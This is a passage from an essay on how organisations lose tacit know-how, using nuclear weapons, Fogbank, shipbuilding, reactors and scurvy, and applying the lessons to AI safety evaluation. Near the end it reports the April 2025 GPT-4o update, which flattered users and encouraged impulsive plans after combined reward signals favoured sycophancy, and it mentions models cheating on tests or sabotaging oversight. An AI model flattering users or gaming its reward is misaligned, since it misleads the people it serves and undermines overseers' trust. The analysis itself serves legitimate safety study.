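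Attempts to copy the first atomic bomb are a separate test of whether written instructions are enough. In 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence a detailed diagram and description of the first American bomb. Soviet scientists set out to copy it with Stalin's full support, and took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to make the original. Britain had people who had worked at Los Alamos, the American laboratory where the bomb was designed, and they compiled a working manual from memory. The British still took five years and ended up with a different design. Early plans for a British atomic research establishment had allowed for fewer than 400 staff, but by 1952 the programme had more than 5,000, not counting industrial workers.

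If a good description were enough, copying should have been much faster than inventing. But both countries also had to build an industry to produce the nuclear material, so nobody can say how long the design work alone would have taken. The first tests outside the United States all seem to have succeeded, which MacKenzie and Spinardi admit is evidence against a strong version of their argument.

Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, did not have to produce its own material. It opened in 1952 with access to Los Alamos's documents, but few of its staff had ever designed a weapon, and the two laboratories were on bad terms. Its first three tests failed or disappointed, and its first success came in March 1955. Even this comparison is imperfect, because Livermore had chosen not to copy what Los Alamos had done.

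### Whether people could forget how to make the bomb

From this evidence, the sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that nuclear weapons could be partly "uninvented". If designers stopped work and trained no successors, a later team would have the documents but would have to redevelop much of the skill. In a newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, they wrote more bluntly that designers' "knowledge dies with them" if they have no successors.

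MacKenzie and Spinardi thought the loss would be only partial. A later team would know that the task was possible, which would help it greatly in deciding where to put effort. It could recruit people with related skills from civilian industries, and it might accept a cruder result that needed less skill. They compare tacit knowledge to friction, which slows things down without stopping them. Losing it makes recovery harder, even for people who have detailed records. A team rebuilding lost AI safety methods would have similar advantages. If it knew that an earlier team had caught a model cheating in a particular way, it would at least know that such cheating could be detected.

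A country could also lose this knowledge without meaning to. MacKenzie and Spinardi expected a test ban to make designers rely much more on computer models. Older designers remembered this happening during the three-year voluntary pause in testing that began in 1958. They had learned the models' limits by seeing predictions turn out wrong. Their successors might never have that experience, and so might trust a simulation in conditions where it was unreliable. Burja's counterfeit understanding can arise in this way.

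The United States stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1992, and this soon gave the prediction a rough test. Benjamin Sims, a sociologist working inside Los Alamos, replied that MacKenzie and Spinardi had looked for the know-how in too few people. In his account, it was spread over many specialties and included knowing how to negotiate between them. The know-how changed when testing ended, because the laboratories then had to vouch for weapons without exploding any, and people developed skills for doing so.

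It is hard to say who was right, because only a full test would show whether the new kind of judgement is as good as the old, and the laboratories no longer carry out such tests. Sims knew the laboratory from within, but an insider may be inclined to think that its competence survived. The two accounts may also be compatible, since a laboratory can gain new skills while it loses the old designers' sense of when a code is wrong.

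Sims's point about negotiation implies that a frontier lab could lose some of its know-how without losing a single expert, if it kept all its evaluators but broke up the team in which they argued with the engineers who train the models. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie 2023) takes a similarly broad view. It treats a weapons complex as a network of materials, competencies, meanings and institutions, and the erosion of tacit knowledge as only one part of dismantling it.

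### When a live teacher helps

In historical cases, the effect of a teacher is mixed with everything else that differed between laboratories or countries. Experiments can isolate that effect, but only for much simpler skills.

Caldwell, Renner and Atkinson (2017), in *Human Teaching and Cumulative Cultural Evolution*, gave 115 students up to half an hour to tie an unfamiliar knot. Some students had only a finished knot and a picture of it. Others also had a booklet of step-by-step pictures. The rest had the booklet and a teacher, a fellow student who had tied the knot earlier in the same class. Teachers could talk and demonstrate with their own string but could not touch the learner's. Raters scored photographs of the results from 1 (nothing done) to 5 (complete and correct), without knowing what help each learner had received.

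| Knot | Finished knot only | With step-by-step pictures | With pictures and a teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrick bend (simple) | 4.78 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| Improved clinch (simple) | 5.00 | 4.85 | 4.80 |
| Purcell prusik loop (complex) | 2.67 | 2.00 | 4.60 |
| Trucker's hitch (complex) | 3.33 | 4.33 | 5.00 |

Having a teacher made a large difference with the complex knots but not with the simple ones, which almost everyone could tie anyway. The pictures may have helped with the trucker's hitch, but across the two complex knots together they were not measurably better than a finished example.

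In terms of Henrich's model, a teacher seems to have reduced the shortfall in copying. On the loop, learners with the booklet averaged 3 points below a perfect score, while those with a teacher averaged 0.4 below. Nobody has converted these points into the model's α, but a reduction close to that size would allow a much smaller group to keep a difficult skill.

The students were not assigned to their groups at random, which weakens the comparison. Nobody recorded what the teachers said, so the benefit could have come from their demonstrations, their corrections or both. The booklet's instructions were also fairly poor, with no hands in the pictures to show how to hold the string, and better ones might have closed part of the gap.

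Lucas, Kings and colleagues (2020), in *The value of teaching increases with tool complexity in cumulative cultural evolution*, tested whether the benefit of teaching builds up over generations. Of their 624 participants, 600 worked in chains of ten and 24 worked alone. Each had five minutes to make a container that would hold as many marbles as possible. Half of the chains made floating containers from a sheet of waterproof paper, which were easy to copy by sight. The others used pipe-cleaners, whose fur hid how the pieces joined. Depending on the chain, people could inspect earlier containers, watch earlier members at work, or get spoken advice from them.

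The paper containers improved over the generations, and how people had learned made no clear difference. Pipe-cleaner containers improved faster in chains with teachers than in chains that only watched, but not clearly faster than in chains that inspected finished containers. The people who watched may have been at a disadvantage, because the timetable kept them from seeing one of the two builds in full.

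Teaching had a clearer effect on whether chains kept a good design. A very good container was usually followed by a worse one, but with pipe-cleaners the drop was smaller in chains with teachers than in the other two kinds. This result is more relevant to the loss of knowledge than the speed of improvement is. Lucas and colleagues note that an earlier experiment on making stone tools also found that teaching reduced losses.

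People who worked alone improved their pipe-cleaner containers about as fast as the chains with teachers did. Each person working alone made ten containers and learned after each one how many marbles it held. Repeated practice may therefore replace a teacher when learners can see their results clearly and have time for many attempts.

In other experiments people did well with even less help. Zwirner and Thornton (2015), in *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture*, had people make baskets for carrying rice. The baskets improved over the generations even when people could only examine finished ones, though there was some evidence that teaching helped further. Zwirner and Thornton were more cautious about earlier experiments in which people had also improved at making paper planes without teachers, because most participants had probably made paper planes before and anyone can copy one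 by following the folds.

### Which skills need personal contact

A skill is most likely to depend on personal contact when experts do not know which details matter. The laser builders could not warn anyone about the capacitor's position if they had never thought it important, but a visitor might see the frame and copy it. Contact also matters when learners cannot tell from the finished work how it was made, as with the pipe-cleaner joints, and when they cannot work out why their own attempts failed.

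Written rules also become less useful when new cases keep differing from old ones. Collins illustrates this with algebra. People who can solve equations know that x means the same thing in chalk as in print, and that it may stand for a different number in the next problem. A list of all such rules would come to resemble a list of every past use of x, and it still would not settle how to use x in future. The weapons designer who gave up on the textbook seems to have had a similar problem.

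By these standards, people probably need little personal contact with the original team to run an existing AI safety test. They can copy the code exactly, which nobody could do with a hand-filed electrode, and the files may include settings the team never thought to mention.

Judging the result is much more like the skills that needed a teacher. Evaluators may not be able to explain what made them suspicious of a score. The published score omits the attempts they abandoned, and each new model may misbehave in a new way. Practice is also less likely to replace a teacher, because evaluators rarely get feedback as clear as a count of marbles, whereas weapons designers could usually agree on whether a test had succeeded.

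Better tools can reduce the need for skill but may not remove it. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq's nuclear programme had searched the scientific literature thoroughly and bought specialised equipment and software from abroad. According to MacKenzie and Spinardi, a shortage of skilled people still held it back, although an Israeli air raid in 1981 had also delayed it. AI safety teams that share good software could save newcomers a lot of work but still leave them unsure how to interpret the output.

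A teacher does not always need to have mastered a skill. The students who taught the complex knots well had learned them earlier in the same class. A researcher who learned a testing procedure last month could probably teach a colleague the steps, if not the judgement.

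## How organisations forget what they stop doing

An organisation with plenty of experts and good teachers can still lose a skill it stops using. Economists have tried to measure how fast this happens, mostly in factories and shipyards, where they can count the products and the hours of work that went into them. Their estimates for wartime shipbuilding range from no loss to losing a quarter of usable experience every month.

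### Adding forgetting to the learning curve

People who make the same thing repeatedly get faster at it, and in aircraft factories they did so at a regular rate. In the standard example, which Hirschmann (1964) explains in *Profit from the Learning Curve*, each doubling of total output cuts the labour needed per plane by a fifth. The eighth plane takes 80 per cent as much labour as the fourth, and the hundredth takes 80 per cent as much as the fiftieth. Savings slow down over time because each doubling takes more planes than the last.

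The ordinary learning curve measures experience by the number of planes ever built, which can never fall. A company that built 100 planes and then closed the line for ten years would still have the experience of 100 planes. Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple dropped this assumption in *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings* (1990). In their version, experience fades unless new production replaces it:

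K(t) = λK(t−1) + q(t)

K(t) is the usable stock of experience in month t, q(t) is that month's output, and λ is the share of the old stock that survives from one month to the next. The rate of knowledge depreciation is 1 − λ. If λ is 1, no experience is lost and the formula gives the ordinary learning curve. Unit cost falls as K rises, just as it did with total output.

Suppose a factory stops production and keeps 96 per cent of its experience each month. After one year it has 61 per cent (0.96^12) of its original experience, and after two years 38 per cent. If each doubling of experience cuts the cost of a unit by 20 per cent, the first unit made after a one-year stop costs about 17 per cent more than the last one made before it. After a two-year stop, it costs about 37 per cent more.

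If a factory runs at constant output, K eventually levels off at q/(1 − λ), which here is 25 months' worth of production. At that point, each month's new experience only replaces what fades. If the factory then halves its output for good, K gradually falls by half and unit cost rises by 25 per cent, even though production never stopped. If it instead stops for a year and then returns to full output, unit cost will still be about 9 per cent above the old level a year after restarting.

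### Liberty ships and the L-1011

Argote, Beckman and Epple tested their formula on monthly output and labour records from the yards that built Liberty ships, the standard cargo ships that the United States produced during the Second World War. According to Thompson's *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (1999), sixteen yards delivered 2,699 of these ships in four years, and the time needed to build one fell from over six months to thirty days. In the researchers' best-known estimate, λ was about 0.75, which would leave a yard with 3 per cent of its experience after an idle year.

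No yard stood idle during the period, so they inferred this figure from the fact that a yard's recent output predicted its productivity better than its total output did. Forgetting would produce that pattern, but so would anything else that made a yard busy and efficient at the same time, such as new cranes or a long run of identical ships.

Peter Thompson searched the contemporary records in the National Archives for such causes. In his first study, Thompson (2001) found that estimates of learning changed once he included the yards' investment in equipment. Some of the apparent productivity gains also came with lower quality. *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?* (Thompson, 2007) estimated forgetting while allowing for changes in the mix of ships that yards built. A yard that switches to an unfamiliar design will slow down even if its workers remember the old one. His estimated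 rates of forgetting were much lower than earlier estimates and "may well be zero".

*The Organisational Forgetting Curve* quotes César Hidalgo, who puts the earlier estimates of knowledge loss at 15 to 25 per cent a month and Thompson's at 3 to 6 per cent. Hidalgo adds that an idle yard would lose half its knowledge in about a year. That is right for the upper end of Thompson's range, but at 3 per cent a month it would take almost two years.

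Lockheed's deliveries of its L-1011 airliner fell from about 40 in 1974 to fewer than ten in 1978, before orders picked up again. In *Learning and Forgetting*, C. Lanier Benkard (2000) used Lockheed's records of the labour that went into individual aircraft. Later planes had needed more labour than earlier ones, which the ordinary learning curve could not explain. A curve that allowed for forgetting fitted the data much better. Benkard estimated that Lockheed kept about 96 per cent of its experience from one month to the next, or 61 per cent over a year. He also found that experience with one version of the plane carried over only partly to the next.

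The table shows the effect of each rate on an organisation that stopped completely for a year, again assuming that each doubling of experience cuts cost by 20 per cent.

| Experience lost per month | Source of the rate | Left after an idle year | Rise in unit cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | Liberty ships, highest early estimate | 3% | about 204% |
| 15% | Liberty ships, lowest early estimate | 14% | about 87% |
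| 6% | Liberty ships, top of Thompson's range | 48% | about 27% |
| 4% | L-1011, Benkard | 61% | about 17% |
| 3% | Liberty ships, bottom of Thompson's range | 69% | about 12% |
| 0% | Liberty ships, also possible according to Thompson | 100% | none |

Benkard's estimate has critics as well. Kleiner, Nickelsburg and Pilarski (2012), in *Organizational and Individual Learning and Forgetting*, argued that simpler causes explained the data at least as well. Nickelsburg and Pilarski had worked on the costs of the MD-80 airliner as economists at McDonnell Douglas, its manufacturer. Their model, which Clement (2011) describes in *Is forgetting a problem?*, included strikes, parts shortages, and the number of existing planes grounded for maintenance. Grounded planes matter because an airline may ask the manufacturer to take replacement parts from unfinished aircraft. With these factors included,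 the model tracked the MD-80's costs closely, even when they rose as the company increased output to meet new orders. Forgetting also became much less important for the L-1011, although the economists had no data on Lockheed's parts shortages and had to use a substitute.

Kleiner and colleagues also found that costs at both companies rose slightly just before and after a strike, then soon returned to normal. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the strikes were fairly short and supervisors and managers took over work on the line while the workers were out. It is therefore of little use for judging what happens when a line closes for years. The point about missing variables is much stronger. Taken together, these studies make a loss of 25 per cent a month hard to believe, while a few per cent is plausible and the true figure could be lower.

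### Staff who leave and staff who get out of practice

A company's experience can shrink because the people who have it leave, or because those who stay get rusty. The shipyard and aircraft studies could not separate the two. They added up the experience of everyone who had ever worked at a company and estimated a single λ for the total, so a welder who left last year counted the same as one still at work.

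David and Brachet (2011), in *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting*, solved this by studying ambulance crews. Their records of trauma-related ambulance runs in Mississippi between 1991 and 2005 let them link performance to individual paramedics. Their version of the formula has separate retention rates for the experience of people who stay (λ) and people who leave (γ), and a third number for how much a newcomer's recent experience is worth compared with a veteran's. To take invented figures, if λ is 0.96, γ is 0.88 and newcomers' recent experience is worth as much as veterans', the average employee's experience loses 4 per cent of its value through lack of practice, and another 8 per cent if that person leaves.

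Among paramedics, turnover accounted for about twice as much forgetting as the decay of individual skills. That ratio probably depends on the job. Paramedics often quit because of low pay, stress and irregular hours, and people who stay only briefly have less experience to forget. Ambulance companies also have to send the nearest crew, so they cannot make up for inexperience by giving the hardest cases to their best people. David and Brachet described earlier evidence on turnover as mixed.

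Their analysis does suggest that written records help veterans refresh their memories and newcomers learn. It also suggests that turnover should do less damage when technology changes quickly, because much of the lost knowledge would soon have been out of date.

Forgetting affects quality as well as speed. *Does Organizational Forgetting Affect Vendor Quality Performance?* followed 2,732 quality improvement projects at 295 suppliers of a car manufacturer and found that some of the gains faded. Slightly slower work after a break costs money, but missed defects may cause harm that nobody notices for some time.

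### Britain's Astute submarines

Factories rarely close for years and then reopen to make the same product. Defence and nuclear projects come closer, although they usually return with a new design. Workers at Barrow-in-Furness, in north-west England, laid the keel of the last Vanguard-class submarine in February 1993 and the next keel, that of HMS Astute, in January 2001. People who fit out and test submarines were busy with the last Vanguard until the late 1990s, but the designers had gone much longer without a similar job, because they had done most of their work on that class in the 1980s.

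The Ministry of Defence had expected Astute to enter service in 2005. In its *Major Projects Report 2009*, the National Audit Office, which audits British government spending, put the delay at 57 months. The forecast cost of the first three submarines had risen to about £3.9 billion, £1.35 billion (53 per cent) more than the ministry had approved. In 2003 the ministry had agreed to put in another £430 million and the builder, BAE Systems, another £250 million. They also brought in experienced engineers from Electric Boat, the American submarine builder, which depended on an ally having kept the skill.

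Those sums set an upper limit on the recovery cost, because much else went wrong. John Schank, Frank Lacroix and colleagues at the research organisation RAND reviewed the programme in *Learning from Experience* (2011). GEC-Marconi, which won the contract in 1997, had little experience of leading a submarine design. Three-dimensional computer modelling, used for the first time on a British submarine, proved much harder than the designers expected. The ministry had also handed responsibility for the design to the contractor and cut back its own technical staff, so it had fewer people who could see that the project was in trouble. Those staff cuts were also a loss of knowledge, but on the customer's side, and the gap in production did not cause them.

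Nobody has worked out how much of the £1.35 billion came from lost skill. The depreciation formula is a poor guide to an eight-year gap, because its rate was estimated over a few years of changing output and some knowledge survives in drawings, tools and people who stay in related jobs. At 4 per cent a month, the formula predicts that a complete stop of eight years would leave 2 per cent of the original experience and make the next unit about three and a half times as expensive. As the stop lengthened, the predicted cost would rise without limit.

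### The Flamanville reactor

France had built more than 50 nuclear reactors by the end of the 1990s, and then had no new ones to build. EDF, the state-controlled electricity company, began work on its next reactor, Flamanville 3 in Normandy, in December 2007. That was 16 years after construction had started on the previous one, Civaux 2, and about eight years after engineers finished it and connected it to the grid in 1999.

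EDF had planned to finish Flamanville 3 in 2012 for €3.3 billion. The reactor first supplied electricity in December 2024, and EDF put the construction cost at €13.2 billion in 2015 prices, not counting interest. Even after adjusting for inflation, that is more than three times the planned cost.

In 2019 Jean-Martin Folz, a former head of the carmaker Peugeot-Citroën, investigated the delays at the request of EDF's chairman. He listed a widespread loss of skills at EDF and its suppliers as one of the causes. But he also found that the original budget and timetable had been unrealistic and that EDF had started building long before the detailed design was ready. He criticised how EDF had organised the project and noted that safety regulations had changed.

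The welding problems show how hard it is to separate these causes. EDF had promised that certain steam pipes would meet an especially high standard, so that its safety analysis could rule out a break. Some of the welds fell short, including eight in places that were very difficult to reach. After the nuclear regulator told EDF in 2019 to repair these eight, the company raised its cost estimate by €1.5 billion. French industry was short of experienced nuclear welders, but the people doing the work had also not been told about the special standard clearly and in time, so even excellent welders could have fallen short of it.

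China built two reactors of the same basic design at Taishan. Work began in 2009 and 2010, and each reactor took about nine years to start running, compared with 17 for Flamanville. China had been building reactors continuously, so the comparison supports the idea that recent practice helps. But China also differed from France in its regulations and labour costs, and its reactors were still several years late, which suggests that the design was difficult even for builders with recent practice.

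In *The costs of the French nuclear scale-up* (2010), Arnulf Grubler found that the cost of each unit of capacity rose during France's original programme, when the country was building reactors one after another. Later research with better cost data found a smaller rise. Regular building evidently did not guarantee falling costs, so regaining the old skills would not by itself have made Flamanville cheap.

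Both projects show that a gap can be expensive even when the organisation survives with its archives intact. Restarting production can also reveal that nobody had fully understood the old process, as American engineers discovered with Fogbank, a secret material used in nuclear warheads.

### Which research work resembles production

The depreciation rates are most useful for work that is repeated in much the same form and has countable output. In AI safety, this includes running a standard set of evaluations on each new model, checking alerts from a monitoring system, and labelling examples of bad behaviour. If experience of such work faded by 4 per cent a month, a team that paused for three months would keep 88 per cent of it, and the next evaluation would take about 4 per cent more effort. Frontier labs release models so often that they seem unlikely to stop this work completely for several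 years while they remain in business.

Staff leaving is probably a greater danger to this kind of work than lack of practice. The ambulance study suggests this, and *Organizational Memory Loss* mentions research on computing projects at 94 American government agencies in which staff turnover disrupted the results. Neither is about research teams, but both concern work that, unlike riveting, depends mostly on knowledge and judgement.

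Software also changes the comparison, because code can preserve steps that people forget. David and Brachet note that skills fade fastest in tasks with a fixed sequence of steps, and those steps are the easiest for researchers to put into code. But a script may stop working when the systems around it change, and by then the team may have forgotten how to repair it.

Large, infrequent projects look more like Astute. A lab might investigate thoroughly whether a new kind of system could sabotage its own oversight, then not attempt anything comparable for two years. By then the model would be different and some of the specialists would have moved to other teams. The steps that require several specialities to work together would be the hardest to restart. Experience with Astute and Flamanville suggests budgeting generously for the restart, but a lab couldn't take a specific percentage from either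 project.

The rates barely apply to discovering a new method or deciding what should count as cheating. Such work has no standard unit of output, so there is no q to put into the formula and no unit cost to track.

Cost is also the wrong measure of forgetting for much of safety research. When a shipyard loses knowledge, its ships take longer to build, and managers can see this in the accounts. But an evaluation team that has forgotten what a suspicious result looks like may finish sooner, because it no longer stops to investigate. To detect this, a lab would have to give the team models with known faults from time to time and count how many of the faults it finds.

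## Methods that work for reasons nobody recorded

Even a team that keeps its experts and stays in practice can lose a method if nobody knows why it works. People find a procedure that gives good results, often by trial and error, and repeat it without knowing which ingredient matters. A change they weren't watching for, such as a new supplier or cleaning process, can then remove that ingredient. Nothing looks wrong, because they still carry out every step they know about. Unless somebody tests the result, they find out only when they need it to work. Even then they may blame the wrong thing, because they never knew why the method worked.

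### The impurity in Fogbank

Fogbank is the code name of a material in some American nuclear warheads, including the W76, which the US Navy carries on submarine missiles. Its composition and purpose are classified. According to the Washington Examiner's *The Fog of War*, the Y-12 plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, made Fogbank from 1975 until 1989, when it completed the last W76. The government later dismantled the production facilities and kept only a pilot plant for small test quantities.

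In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after the warheads, began a programme to refurbish the W76 and needed more Fogbank. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined what happened next in *Nuclear Weapons* (2009). NNSA knew from the start that Fogbank was one of the programme's biggest risks, and it had a sensible plan to build a new factory early enough to leave two years for relearning the process. Meanwhile, staff would practise in the pilot plant and develop a substitute that was easier to make.

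NNSA did not follow the plan. The factory opened about a year late, partly because of a dispute over safety rules. Work at the pilot plant stopped in 2003, when NNSA moved the money to other weapons. After it resumed in 2004, staff learned that certain techniques greatly affected the product's quality, but they did less of this work than planned. NNSA had already dropped the substitute, partly because it had made Fogbank before and was confident it could do so again. Its review of an earlier refurbishment described this kind of assumption as often wrong.

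In March 2007 NNSA discovered problems with the final batches of Fogbank. It declared a "Code Blue", making Fogbank a priority for the weapons laboratories and factories, but the effort failed and the first refurbished warhead was delayed from September 2007 to September 2008. NNSA later announced that it had been making good Fogbank since spring 2008.

Los Alamos published an explanation in its *Nuclear Weapons Journal* in 2009, which TWZ's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* summarises. Most of the people who had run the original process were no longer available, so engineers reconstructed it from historical records. Their material was purer than the original, which caused the problem. The old purification step had left behind an impurity that slightly altered the material's structure, and a later step depended on that change. Nobody had documented, tested or controlled this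 effect. Once the engineers understood it, they worked out how much of the impurity they needed, added it in a separate step and monitored the amount.

The original scientists had recorded production failures similar to the new ones, so they may have run into the same problem without learning its cause.

### Whether NNSA forgot the recipe

According to GAO, NNSA no longer knew how to make Fogbank, because its records from the 1980s were thin and nearly everyone with experience of the work had gone. NNSA rejected this in an August 2009 FAQ, reproduced in full in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009). The agency said it had neither lost the recipe nor forgotten how to make the material. It said it had closed a factory and then had to build another, which is always difficult for a complex material. It conceded that the retirement of experienced staff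 had made the job harder.

Enough of the record survived for engineers to reconstruct the steps, as NNSA said, but the recipe was incomplete, because following those steps in a new building produced unusable material. GAO was right that the agency could no longer make Fogbank, but its two reasons explain only part of the difficulty. On the public account, nobody had ever known that the impurity mattered, so the agency could not have forgotten it. Fuller notes on the procedure would not have included it, although old purity measurements might have led the engineers to it sooner. The retired staff could not have explained it either, but they might have recognised a bad batch earlier.

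The recovery cost is also uncertain. GAO counted $69 million in extra spending: $22 million to solve the production problems, $23 million for the substitute, and $24 million to keep the warhead assembly plant on standby. The Washington Examiner treated the $23 million as additional, which would make the total $92 million. The $22 million is probably the closest estimate of what the missing knowledge cost.

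GAO also noted that the factory opened a year late, which almost exactly matched the warhead's delay. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, which is critical of spending on nuclear weapons, blamed bad management rather than a lack of expertise. This is a fair explanation of the delay. Better management would have given the programme more time, but staff would still have had to discover the role of the impurity.

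Both sides of the wider argument had a stake in how serious the loss looked. NukeWatch's *Curating the Stockpile* recounts that people had used Fogbank to argue that the United States needed a new warhead design because it could not maintain the old ones. NukeWatch, which hopes for eventual disarmament, concluded instead that NNSA had only needed to give the problem some priority.

### How the navy's cure for scurvy stopped working

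Unlike NNSA, whose tests rejected the bad batches, the Royal Navy had no such test for the juice it gave sailors to prevent scurvy. Scurvy eventually kills, and it is caused by a lack of vitamin C, which nobody had identified at the time.

The naval surgeon James Lind showed in 1747 that oranges and lemons cured scurvy, but he had no theory of why. The James Lind Library calls his method "controlled empiricism" and notes that he gave no reason for his choice of treatments. In 1799 the navy ordered lemon juice for all its ships on foreign service. The naval hospital at Haslar had 1,457 admissions for scurvy in 1780 and two in all from 1806 to 1810, according to the blog Idle Words (2010).

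Many people believed that the acid in the juice cured scurvy. In *Dr. Trotter, on Citric Acid* (1800), the naval physician Thomas Trotter reported that he had cured scurvy with citric acid crystals, which he said worked as well as the freshest fruit. Citric acid contains no vitamin C, so his patients must have recovered for some other reason, perhaps because they were also eating fresh food.

This belief made a later change of supplier look harmless. In 1860 the Admiralty began replacing Mediterranean lemons with West Indian limes, mainly because it preferred to buy from British plantations. People used "lemon" and "lime" loosely for either fruit, and the limes were more acidic, so they seemed likely to work even better. Harriette Chick and her colleagues later found that fresh lime juice is only about a quarter as potent as fresh lemon juice (*The relative content of antiscorbutic principle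 in limes and lemons*, 1918). The navy's juice was weaker still because it had stood in open tanks and passed through copper pipes, and air and copper both help destroy the vitamin.

Nobody noticed for fifteen years. Scurvy can take up to six months to appear in a healthy person who gets no vitamin C, and by then steamships usually reached port much sooner. *Nourishing food, clean air and exercise* (Armston-Sheret, 2024) adds that better diets also made it harder to establish whether lime juice worked. Sailors still received juice and stayed healthy, largely for other reasons.

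In 1875 George Nares led a naval expedition towards the North Pole. Half the men in his sledging party had scurvy within five weeks. Some of the men who stayed on the ship and drank their lime juice every day got it too.

The puzzle got worse in the 1890s, when a British expedition spent three years in Franz Josef Land, in the Arctic. The men who ate fresh polar bear meat stayed healthy. The ship's crew disliked bear and ate preserved meat instead. They all showed signs of scurvy and two died, even though the doctor, Reginald Koettlitz, watched each of them swallow lime juice. Koettlitz concluded that scurvy was poisoning by "ptomaines", which bacteria supposedly produced in tainted meat.

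The ptomaine theory was wrong, but it fitted these cases better than the old belief in acid or vegetables did. It could also explain why lemon juice had worked earlier, since the acid might have neutralised the poison. *The Lime-Juice Ration*, a medical editorial from 1900, describes some experimental evidence for the theory. Frederick Jackson, who led the Franz Josef Land expedition, and Vaughan Harley had fed monkeys tinned meat. Those given meat from a freshly opened tin stayed free of scurvy, while those given meat that had stood open for days developed what looked like the disease. A daily apple or banana made it milder but did not prevent it. The editorial suggested that lime juice might be a "mere fetich" and that cleaner ships, shorter voyages and better food deserved some of the credit for the navy's health.

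On Robert Falcon Scott's first Antarctic expedition, from 1901 to 1904, medical staff inspected every tin before the cook served it, but the men still got scurvy. Fresh seal meat and home-grown cress cured them. Scott inferred that the tins had contained traces of poison too small to taste, so he replaced the preserved meat in his sledging rations with seal. To save weight he had the seal boiled repeatedly, not knowing that this destroyed the vitamin C that made it a cure. He and both his companions developed symptoms on the main journey south.

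Doctors in 1900 could still read the right advice on scurvy, so Idle Words overstates a little when it describes the cure as lost. *The understanding of scurvy during the heroic age of Antarctic exploration* (Guly, 2011) describes two main theories of its cause at the start of that period, one of which was a lack of fruit and vegetables. The editorial of 1900 quotes a medical reference work that still recommended fresh vegetables, fruit or their juice as the only sure prevention. But doctors had no good reason to trust this advice over the ptomaine theory. Since they had never known what was in the juice, they could not tell whether the remedy was wrong or the navy was buying bad juice.

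Researchers needed a quick way to compare foods. Axel Holst and Theodor Frölich provided one in 1907 by producing scurvy in guinea pigs, which, like humans, cannot make vitamin C. According to Guly, the vitamin explanation was generally accepted by about 1920, though some people did not accept it until chemists isolated vitamin C in 1932.

### Improving a wheel without understanding it

In *Causal understanding is not necessary for the improvement of culturally evolving technology* (2019), Maxime Derex, Jean-François Bonnefon and colleagues tested whether people can get very good at something they do not understand. They gave people a wheel with four spokes and a weight that could slide along each spoke, and asked them to place the weights so that the wheel rolled down a track as fast as possible. The wheel's speed depends on two things: weights near the hub make it easier to turn, and an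 uneven arrangement can give it a push at the start.

The participants worked in chains of five. Each person had five attempts and could see the previous person's last two wheels and their speeds. The wheels got faster along the chains. But when the researchers showed participants pairs of wheels and asked which would be faster, people late in a chain did no better than people early in it. Participants had mostly kept what worked and adjusted it slightly.

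In other chains, participants also passed on a written theory of how the wheel worked, but the wheels did not improve any faster. Most people wrote about only one of the two factors, and learners who received such a theory explored fewer kinds of arrangement. The belief in acid similarly drew the navy's attention to the acidity of limes, which did not matter.

In *Technical reasoning is important for cumulative technological culture* (2021), François Osiurak and colleagues disputed the first study's main conclusion. They repeated part of the experiment and found that understanding did increase as the wheels improved. The first study still shows that good results are poor evidence of understanding. But the two studies' results differ on how much people learn along the way, so it would be wrong to conclude from the first that understanding is unimportant.

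The wheel task was also unusually forgiving. Participants learned the speed of each wheel straight away, and the track never changed. Someone who had only inherited a fast wheel would have struggled more if the researchers had secretly altered the track and stopped reporting speeds, which is roughly what happened to the navy.

### The GPT-4o update

AI developers get measurements straight away, but a measurement helps only if it covers what has changed. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it much more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

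In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback from users. A few days later it gave a fuller account in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company trains its models with several reward signals, each scoring their answers on something different. The GPT‑4o update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial individually, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

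Suppose, for example, that the primary signal subtracts three points for a flattering answer and two new signals each add two. With only one of the new signals, flattery still lowers the score by one point, but with both it raises the score by one, and training starts to encourage it. Testing each change on its own would not have revealed the problem.

OpenAI usually tested many small adjustments separately, combined them, and then evaluated the combined model before launch, so it had a chance to catch the interaction between them. Its automated evaluations looked good, but none of those it used to decide on launches measured sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new version, perhaps because it flattered them.

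The best warning came from experienced OpenAI staff, who chat with each new model in what the company calls "vibe checks". Some of them reported that this one felt slightly off. They did not identify the problem as sycophancy, and several were more concerned about the model's tone and style. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable numbers and launched the model. Experts' judgement is easy to overrule in a meeting when they cannot fully put it into words, as the weapons designers could not. OpenAI later called the decision wrong and promised to let such concerns block a launch.

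As with Fogbank, OpenAI changed a process for good reasons without seeing that the change removed something that had been preventing a problem. But nobody at OpenAI had forgotten anything, and the company failed to use what some of its staff knew. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and the company's published guidelines for its models already discouraged it. Researchers there were also studying related problems, but their work had not yet become part of the launch process.

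Recovery was also far easier for OpenAI than for NNSA. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day. The rollback took about 24 hours. NNSA could not do the same because its old factory no longer existed. A lab that keeps its old model weights can go back to a version that worked, even if nobody knows why it worked, at least until the lab needs a new model.

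OpenAI's account is also more a hypothesis than a finding. The company called it an early assessment and wrote that each change "may have played a part". To be certain, it would have had to retrain the model with different combinations of the changes and compare the results. Three changes have eight combinations, including the one with no changes, and ten have 1,024. Software makes this sort of experiment possible, as it never was for the navy, but nobody can afford to test every combination on a large model.

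### How well developers can explain their training

The evidence from 2026 is mixed. OpenAI found the cause of ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins, but only after the habit had spread, and such mentions are easy to spot and count.

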